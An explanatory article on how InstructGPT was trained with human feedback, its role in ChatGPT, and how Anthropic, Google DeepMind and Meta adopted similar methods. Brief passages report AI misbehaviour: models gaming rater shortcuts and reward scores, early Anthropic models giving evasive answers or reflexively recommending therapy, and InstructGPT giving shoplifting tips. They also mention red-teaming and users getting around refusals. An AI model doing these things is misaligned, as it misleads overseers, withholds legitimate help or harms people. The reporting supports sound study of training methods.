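# InstructGPT and its influence on ChatGPT and on training from human feedback across the AI industry

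## What was InstructGPT, and how was it trained?

InstructGPT is a set of language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained to follow written instructions. OpenAI's alignment team made them by further training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, at sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The core technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from human judgments. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced the models in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the technical account in March.

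InstructGPT was meant to fix a problem that came from how GPT-3 learned. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, GPT-3 learned to predict the next piece of text on pages from the internet. That is a different goal from doing what a user asks, so users had to present a task as text to continue. Someone who wanted a summary would paste in a few articles, each followed by its summary, then add the new article and "tldr" for GPT-3 to complete. In Arize's interview *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, described this as a way to "trick the model into performing useful work". Researchers call a prompt with worked examples a few-shot prompt.

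GPT-3 often failed to follow plain requests. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing prompts. These could plausibly come next on a web page of writing exercises, but they were useless as an answer. InstructGPT wrote the story. The team chose the prompt to show this difference but did not handpick the answers. They call the gap between predicting text and helping the user a misalignment. By alignment they mean making a model act on its user's intentions, though whose intentions should count is disputed.

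### Earlier work and credit

Little in InstructGPT's training method was new by 2022, and OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique" in its announcement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had used it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify as a formula.

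Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The method worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. The results were weaker for summaries, where even after 60,000 comparisons the models copied whole sentences from the source. The team called them "smart copiers". One likely reason is that some labelers, the people paid to judge the answers, used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and a model trained on ratings learns the raters' shortcuts as well as their standards.

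In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labelers, giving them detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model beat human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. InstructGPT later used the same ranking loss and penalty for drift, almost unchanged. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu, Ouyang and others applied the approach to whole books, whose summaries are hard for people to judge directly.

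Many people share the credit for InstructGPT. The paper that Ouyang and colleagues posted on 4 March 2022 lists twenty authors, nine of them as primary authors. Ouyang is listed first, and Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team. Ouyang had a background in cognitive science, and the publication list *Long Ouyang* includes papers from the Cognitive Science Society's 2012 and 2018 meetings. Ouyang doesn't seem to have originated the idea of applying these methods to GPT-3. Lowe told Arize that Paul Christiano, then the alignment team's manager, wrote the original proposal. Ouyang's second place on the 2020 summarization paper doesn't indicate rank either, because its team randomized the order of four names.

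### Step one: imitation

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates agreed with the researchers on rankings and on spotting sensitive content. The team needed instructions to train on, but people rarely sent any to GPT-3 because it didn't follow them, so the labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on answers to those prompts, released it in beta in January 2021, and from then on collected the prompts that customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models. Of the customer prompts, 45.6% asked for generated text such as stories or advertisements, and 12.4% were open questions. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

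The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers written by labelers. It used about 13,000 training prompts, of which labelers had written 11,295 and customers 1,430. There were somewhat fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the team made several training examples from a single labeler-written instruction by swapping its sample cases. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens (word pieces) for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers'.

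### Step two: a model of what labelers prefer

Writing good answers is slow, and ranking them is faster. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers saw between four and nine answers from the team's models and ranked them from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how much people would like that answer. Training lowers this loss:

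$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer the labeler preferred, and b is the one the labeler ranked lower. D is the set of human comparisons, and E is an average over it. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives the two answers the scores r_θ(x, a) and r_θ(x, b). K is the number of answers ranked, and the bracketed K over 2 is the number of pairs among them. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

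Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first. If the labeler preferred the first, the pair adds about 0.31 to the loss before averaging. If the labeler preferred the second, it adds about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the labeler's order. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same result. The team shifted all scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

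Ranking is efficient because a single ranking yields many pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. But the pairs overlap, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step. They then used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT models of every size, because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.

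### Step three: reinforcement learning

The last step needed no new human labels. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusted the model to make answers that scored better than expected more likely, while limiting how much any single update could change it. The model wrote 256,000 answers in total, about eight per prompt.

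The reward model is only an approximation, learned from a limited set of answers. A model that chases its score hard enough can end up with text that scores well and that people dislike. To guard against this, the team subtracted a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model drifts from the one it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) For the version called PPO-ptx, which is what "InstructGPT" normally means in the paper, the full objective J builds on a penalized reward R:

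$$R(x,a) = r_\theta(x,a)-\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\phi(a\mid x)-\log \pi_0(a\mid x)\big]$$

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

Training aims to maximize J. In the formula for R, a is now any answer to prompt x, r_θ is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The model in training is π_φ, with parameters φ, and π_0 is the fine-tuned model it started from. The log-ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that these two models give the answer. The formula for J averages R over customer prompts and the answers the model in training writes to them. Its last term rewards the model for still predicting z, a passage of GPT-3's original pretraining text, well, and γ sets the weight of that term. Setting γ to zero gives the simpler version, which the team calls PPO.

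An answer might have a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5, meaning the model is now about 148 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward falls to 1.5. The team used a β of 0.02, which would reduce the reward by only 0.1. In tests, values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with a β of 2.

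### What the tests found

In the main test, labelers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT (B for billion parameters) to the 175B GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. Lowe and Diogo Almeida had each spent an hour looking for a good few-shot prompt, and the team used Almeida's because it got the higher score from the reward model. A longer search might have found a better prompt and narrowed the gap.

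The best-known finding is that labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The published chart shows this indirectly, by comparing each model with the 175B SFT model. Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's more often than they preferred the 175B GPT-3's answers to the SFT model's.

The team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, because the original test prompts were written for a model that follows instructions, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results did not change significantly. The team also checked whether InstructGPT was favored only by the labelers whose preferences had shaped it. New labelers, hired from the same companies but without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a related experiment, reward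 models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of labelers they had not seen 69.6% of the time. These rates are close to the highest one could expect, since the training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The results support the claim that the preferences carry over to similar contractors working from similar instructions, but they don't support a much broader claim.

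The team also compared InstructGPT with the main alternative of the time, fine-tuning on academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. It trained the 175B GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering, which dominate academic collections, made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This is good evidence that customers' prompts were better training material for serving those customers, though the results might have been different on academic tasks.

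All the results so far are based only on labelers' preferences. The labelers also put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Tests of specific faults reveal more about what had changed, and their results are more mixed.

- **Invented facts.** On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing, labelers found made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.
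- **Truthfulness.** On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the March paper's introduction reports truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as from GPT-3, yet its results section calls the gain small but significant. The conference version by Ouyang and colleagues drops the "twice" and says only "more often". Both versions thank two outside researchers for noticing that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains.
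- **Toxicity.** InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage vanished. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, the 175B InstructGPT got an average toxicity score of 0.40 from an automatic rater, against 0.29 for GPT-3.
- **Bias.** Two tests that compare paired sentences, differing for example only in "he" and "she", showed no significant improvement.

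The toxicity result makes sense because training rewarded InstructGPT for following prompts, and it got better at following them whether they were kind or nasty. For example, it gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

### The alignment tax and the cost of training

Training on customers' tasks made the models worse at some other things. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they worried about it for a practical reason: if aligned models are less capable, people have a motive to use unaligned ones. The pretraining term in the objective was their remedy. These are their scores for the 175B models, with no worked examples in the prompt:

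| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1 score) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU score) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, picking a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 78.1% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. On DROP without worked examples in the prompt, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost, but with examples the model scored 33.3 against GPT-3's 35.3. Reinforcement learning did not cause all of the loss on DROP, since the SFT model, which had only imitated labelers, already scored just 15.8 without examples. The pretraining mix also doubled the time that reinforcement learning took. A stronger KL penalty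 would have required less computation, but in tests on the 1.3B model, even a β of 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it cut the reward sharply.

Training InstructGPT took far less compute than training GPT-3. The 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine running at a million billion operations per second for one day. OpenAI concluded that so little training could teach the model few new abilities, and that it mostly "unlocks" ones GPT-3 already had. The team also argued that, for its customers' language tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models. The compute figures give that argument some support, but they exclude human labor. In the checklist attached to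 the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had disclosed the labelers' hourly wage and total pay.

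## How much of ChatGPT came from InstructGPT?

OpenAI reused InstructGPT's training method and dataset for ChatGPT, and half of the people who wrote the InstructGPT paper helped to make ChatGPT. OpenAI also used a newer base model, trained it on conversations and released it in a free chat window. People still disagree about which of these made ChatGPT a success.

OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years after the first InstructGPT model. In January 2021 it offered an early version of InstructGPT as a beta on its API, the service that lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. On 27 January 2022 it made the InstructGPT models the API's default, which OpenAI described as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, followed in March. On 28 November OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another instruction-following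 model for developers, and on 30 November it launched ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI kept and what it added

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT "a sibling model to InstructGPT" and said it had used the same methods, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". For both, OpenAI trained a model to imitate example answers, trained a reward model on rankings, and then applied reinforcement learning with PPO. For ChatGPT, it also reused the InstructGPT dataset, which it rewrote as dialogue and mixed with new conversations.

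Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of the new conversations, and could consult a model's suggestions as they wrote. For the rankings, OpenAI took chats between trainers and the model, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. The reward model could therefore learn what makes a good reply partway through a conversation.

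OpenAI went through this process several times. Earlier in 2022, OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, who invented PPO, had explained the reason on the podcast TalkRL. Training moves a model's answers away from the ones people ranked, and new rankings let the team correct the reward model before training continues.

In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike said that much of the feedback was of the same kind as for InstructGPT, with some new criteria for an assistant. The assistant should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, say that it is an AI, and refuse tasks it isn't supposed to do. ChatGPT's stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" came out of this training. Leike said nobody explicitly put it in, but raters ranked it highly. The training worked less well for follow-up questions. OpenAI admitted at launch that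 its models usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking.

OpenAI illustrated the difference between the two models with a question based on a false premise: "Tell me about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015". InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus "was very excited to be here". ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to pretend he had come in 2015 and said he might be surprised by smartphones and by no longer being everyone's hero. This clearly shows the behavior OpenAI wanted, but it is a single example that OpenAI chose. OpenAI didn't specify which InstructGPT model wrote the first answer, so the improvement could come from the dialogue training, the newer base model or both.

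That base model was a large change. The InstructGPT models in the paper started from GPT-3, while ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI gave no model size, number of conversations or rankings, or PPO settings, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of ChatGPT's training data came from InstructGPT.

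Ten of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors are among the 87 people in ChatGPT's acknowledgments: Ouyang, Lowe, Leike, Schulman, Almeida, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright, Katarina Slama, Sandhini Agarwal and Xu Jiang, whom OpenAI lists as Roger Jiang. But different people led the two projects. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel introduced Schulman as having led the creation of ChatGPT, while Schulman told TalkRL that he "wasn't a core contributor" to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with its reinforcement learning software. Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author, and Lowe, its co-leader, appear well down the ChatGPT list.

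OpenAI also used InstructGPT as a baseline when deciding whether to release ChatGPT. Schulman told Heaven that the team worried most about ChatGPT's tendency to make things up. Since InstructGPT and other language models were already public, the team reasoned that ChatGPT was fit to launch if it was more factual and safer than those models. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was slightly better on both counts.

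### The InstructGPT that customers used

The main InstructGPT models on OpenAI's API, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were different from the ones in the paper. OpenAI trained them with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning, without PPO, on answers that people wrote and on model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7.

| Model | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
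| InstructGPT in the March 2022 paper | GPT-3 | SFT, then PPO |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO with a reward model |
| ChatGPT at launch | GPT-3.5 | SFT including dialogues, then PPO |

OpenAI disclosed part of this in its January 2022 announcement. In the main text, it presented RLHF as its "core technique" and said that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. In a footnote, it added that the API versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication. OpenAI named FeedME in its model index for researchers, a documentation page from late 2022 that also made the name GPT-3.5 public. Until then, outsiders had no clear way of knowing that text-davinci-002 had a newer base model than GPT-3.

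Few readers seem to have noticed the footnote. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) reported that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 and presented the result as the new default. On TalkRL, even Schulman blurred the public model with the RL-trained one, describing InstructGPT as the model that anyone could try on OpenAI's website and, a few minutes later, as "this RL trained instruction following model".

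The mistake also affected research. One researcher noticed that text-davinci-002 was oddly confident in very specific answers, a narrowing known as mode collapse, and published the finding under a title attributing it to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) withdrew that explanation, which no one had challenged even though the researcher had talked about the behavior "for months to dozens of people". The observations were still valid, and models actually trained with RLHF showed similar behavior, but text-davinci-002 was no longer direct evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause.

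In February 2025 a critic raised the matter again on the forum LessWrong, accusing OpenAI of lying about its research. The critic argued that OpenAI had left readers with a false belief for ten months of 2022, and challenged others to find anyone who had read the announcement correctly at the time. A defender replied that OpenAI never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, and that individual researchers had cleared up the confusion. The defender conceded that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to correct it.

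The claim that OpenAI lied is hard to support, because OpenAI disclosed in the footnote that the method differed. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that left out PPO, when the main text had just presented reinforcement learning as the core technique. Some researchers count training on a model's own top-rated answers as a simple kind of reinforcement learning, which would make the wording fairer, but OpenAI itself labeled FeedME as supervised fine-tuning.

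The loose use of the name "InstructGPT" also affects accounts of ChatGPT's origins. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that it came from "the same language model as InstructGPT". That description fits text-davinci-002 but not the paper's models, which OpenAI built on GPT-3. Because the default API models had skipped PPO, the last step in the paper's method, any success they had with customers in 2022 is weak evidence of how much that step helped. OpenAI returned to PPO with text-davinci-003, which it released two days before ChatGPT.

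### What made ChatGPT a success?

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so successful. According to an account quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million users within five days. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tried the chat model before its release and "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". GPT-4 had already finished training, so staff were comparing ChatGPT with a much stronger model.

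After ChatGPT's release, its makers mostly attributed its success to how easy it was to use. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable" and better at inferring what people wanted. Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. In the interview with Arize, Lowe said GPT-3.5 had only become popular once people could use it for free and "in the form of an assistant". Ouyang added that few people knew InstructGPT was open to the public, though anyone could get free credits to try it.

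These accounts don't rule out that training contributed. Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data "had a big positive impact", and Leike said the team had made the model "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". A chat window is also more useful when the model behind it can hold a conversation. And the makers were explaining a success that had surprised them. Leike said "we don't understand. We don't know" when asked what was driving ChatGPT's popularity.

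In early 2023, LessWrong users argued about how much credit RLHF deserved for ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the technique was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation worked nearly as well. A critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. (The critic was apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong; a footnote Christiano added later refers to "Oliver's comments below".) The critic argued that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success, which he guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

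Christiano pointed out that the critic's premise was wrong. GPT-3.5 was a significantly more capable base model than GPT-3, and OpenAI had already trained instruction-following models in between. Christiano thought three other things mattered more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, it was much easier to access, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He believed that if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning on good dialogues, "the effect would have been very similar".

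Earlier chatbots had run into trouble when users provoked them into saying offensive or bizarre things, and the critic's better argument was that RLHF gave developers much finer control over such behavior. On this view, a company decides whether it can release a chatbot by looking at its worst answers rather than its average quality. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and which, according to one unconfirmed account, Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Someone else in the thread replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since text-davinci-002 had not gone through PPO either and did not repeat itself the way Bing did.

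Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gives the critic some support. Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from its training on human preferences, but also said that users could easily write prompts that got around the refusals. Trainers can also write refusals into example dialogues, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the only way ChatGPT could have learned them.

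To separate the two views, someone would have to train two chatbots from the same GPT-3.5 base with similar budgets for human labor. One would only learn to imitate good dialogues, while the other would then also go through reinforcement learning. The test would offer both in the same free chat window and measure how much people liked and used them, and how often hostile users could make them misbehave. Adding text-davinci-002 to the test would help show how much the interface contributed on its own.

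Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest controlled test is in the InstructGPT paper, where labelers preferred 175B models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to the 175B SFT model, which was trained only to imitate human demonstrations. This is evidence that reinforcement learning improved the answers, but the test used an older base model and paid judges, and most of its prompts were single instructions.

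A more direct comparison of the API models comes from Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which pits text-davinci-003 against text-davinci-002. The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Sorting reviews with examples.** On 250 Yelp reviews, with four worked examples in the prompt, the newer model was right 87.2% of the time and the older one 91.6%.
- **Sorting reviews without examples.** The newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about level with what the older model achieved with examples.
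- **Writing.** The newer model was much better at rhyme and meter.
- **Length.** Its outputs were about 65% longer. For a summary of one sentence it used 42 words on average, against 23.

The gain without examples matters for ChatGPT because ordinary users rarely include worked examples in their questions. But Scale was not a neutral judge, since it had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for the newer model. The two models may also have differed in their training data, and text-davinci-002 is an imperfect stand-in for a model without RLHF. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Leike was asked where FeedME's top-rated answers came from and replied, "A mix of previously trained models". If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 had learned from RLHF indirectly, and the comparison would understate what RLHF adds.

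Schulman's later view was close to Christiano's. According to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built – OpenAI cofounder John Schulman*, a machine-written summary of his 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman thought that repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning could have come close to ChatGPT. Together with Scale's mixed results, this makes it doubtful that RLHF accounts for most of ChatGPT's success. The critic's argument about worst answers is harder to judge, because Scale did not test either model against users trying to provoke it.

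## Did other AI companies adopt the same method?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all trained chat models from the same main parts as InstructGPT: human comparisons of answers, a reward model that learns from them, and further training to raise the reward model's scores. Anthropic didn't copy its version from OpenAI but built it at the same time, from the same earlier papers. Each company also changed something important in the method, and since 2024 developers have replaced large parts of it.

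### Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in 2021. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had coauthored the 2017 paper that used human feedback to train Atari players and simulated robots. In December 2021, a month before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI adopted this definition and credited the Anthropic paper. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI and is an author of both papers.

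The 2021 paper tested one of the ideas behind RLHF, though without using reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues compared models trained to tell better answers from worse ones with models trained only to imitate good answers. Learning from comparisons worked much better when quality came in many grades, as it does for summaries, but made little difference on pass-or-fail questions, such as whether a piece of code works.

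Anthropic's full RLHF paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came out in April 2022, about a month after OpenAI's. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with PPO and a KL penalty, an approach they credited to the 2020 summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues. They contrasted their work with InstructGPT, which they described as a similar project, and Ouyang and colleagues likewise called Anthropic's work "concurrent". The dates support this, since a month would hardly have been enough for Anthropic to collect its data and retrain its models on a roughly weekly schedule.

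The two methods also differed. Anthropic skipped the stage in which the model imitates labelers' answers and instead used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it always had a long prompt of good example conversations. Its reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for InstructGPT. Anthropic also trained for harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues considered perhaps the main difference from InstructGPT. Some workers asked the model for help, while others tried to provoke it into harmful answers, such as advice on robbing a bank.

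Anthropic also reported a different result on the alignment tax. After RLHF, its small models did worse on standard language tests, but its 13B and 52B models did better when given no worked examples and about as well when given some. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. But these scores were averages that left out translation and reading comprehension tests like SQuADv2 and DROP, where InstructGPT had lost the most. So the tax isn't universal, but Anthropic's models may still have had the particular losses OpenAI found.

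To train its model to be harmless, Anthropic had workers try to provoke it and pick the *more* harmful of two answers. The model learned what to avoid but very little about what a good reply looks like. As a result, some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

In December 2022 Anthropic published a different way to train for harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgments of harm with an AI's judgments, guided by a list of about ten written principles. The training had two stages:

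1. **Critique and revision.** A model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, criticized its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example it first named an app for hacking a neighbor's wifi, then revised its answer to advise against doing so. It could repeat this several times with different principles. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.
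2. **AI comparisons.** The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI chose the answer that better fit a principle. Anthropic mixed these choices with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Constitutional AI kept the reward model, the reinforcement learning and half of the human feedback. Bai and colleagues wrote that it "partially replaces" RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the new models as less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human judgments of harm. The test somewhat favored the new method because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while its earlier workers had rewarded evasive ones. Less evasive answers were one of the method's goals, though, so this preference doesn't invalidate the improvement.

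### Google DeepMind

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had also been involved from the start, when its researchers coauthored the 2017 paper with OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who coauthored OpenAI's 2019 work on GPT-2, later joined DeepMind and worked on its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues) described Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

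Sparrow answered factual questions and could search Google for evidence. Its main new idea was to split "good behavior" into 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice. Raters were given one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. DeepMind trained one reward model to predict whether Sparrow had broken a given rule, and others to predict which answers people preferred. It then trained Sparrow on the combined rewards, using an algorithm called A2C instead of PPO. Some of this training used conversations in which Sparrow wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages.

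Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When Glaese and colleagues trained a version only on people's preferences, people liked its answers much more, but it broke the rules more often. The InstructGPT results had hinted that a model can get better at pleasing users without getting any safer, and this result is stronger evidence of that.

Google's later Gemini models followed InstructGPT's sequence more closely. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on the first generation, Google collected prompts, fine-tuned the models on example answers, trained a reward model on human feedback, and finished with reinforcement learning. Models wrote some of the example answers, and people sometimes revised them. Google also tested two versions of a Gemini model on questions about images, one trained with imitation alone and the other with imitation and RLHF.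 Raters favored the RLHF version by 0.22 points on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. This is direct evidence that RLHF improved a commercial model's answers, though the gain was modest and the test covered only one kind of task.

### Meta

Meta came later, in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) said that no openly released model was a suitable substitute for products like ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, and presented Llama 2-Chat as an attempt to provide one.

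Meta began with supervised fine-tuning and stopped after collecting 27,540 example answers, because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. It then focused on collecting comparisons of answers, gathering more than 1.4 million. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since the two goals can conflict. Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

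Touvron and colleagues took their ranking loss from the InstructGPT paper and added a margin, m, which was larger when labelers had a stronger preference. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss on one pair is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)-m\big)$$

An illustrative margin of 1.0 raises the loss for the earlier example scores of 2.0 and 1.0 from about 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart.

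Meta's biggest change was in how it used the scores. For its first four RLHF versions, it relied on rejection sampling, in which the model generated many answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned it on the ones the reward model scored highest. OpenAI's FeedME was similar, but labelers picked the top answers. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version. The third version got worse at writing rhymes because Meta had trained it only on samples from the second. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions.

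In Meta's test, human raters preferred the 70B model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and rated the two equal on 31.5%. The test used about 4,000 prompts, none of them on coding or reasoning.

### Copying, common ancestry and ChatGPT

All of these papers cite Ouyang and colleagues, but for different things:

| Paper | What it cites InstructGPT for | Main credit for its reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
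| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | A similar project, for contrast | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Glaese and colleagues | The cycle of gathering judgments and retraining, along with Stiennon and colleagues | Anthropic's April 2022 paper |
| Touvron and colleagues | The ranking loss, and the value of a KL penalty | Stiennon and colleagues |
| *Gemini* | Fine-tuning on example answers, along with two other papers | An Anthropic paper |

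Meta's ranking loss is the clearest case of borrowing, but both it and the sequence of imitation, reward model and PPO go back to the 2020 summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues. So when two companies share a technique, it's often because both read that paper or employed people who had worked on the same projects. InstructGPT added evidence that the technique worked on the wide range of tasks that paying customers cared about. A company could act on that evidence without copying any formula, and its citations wouldn't necessarily show that it had done so.

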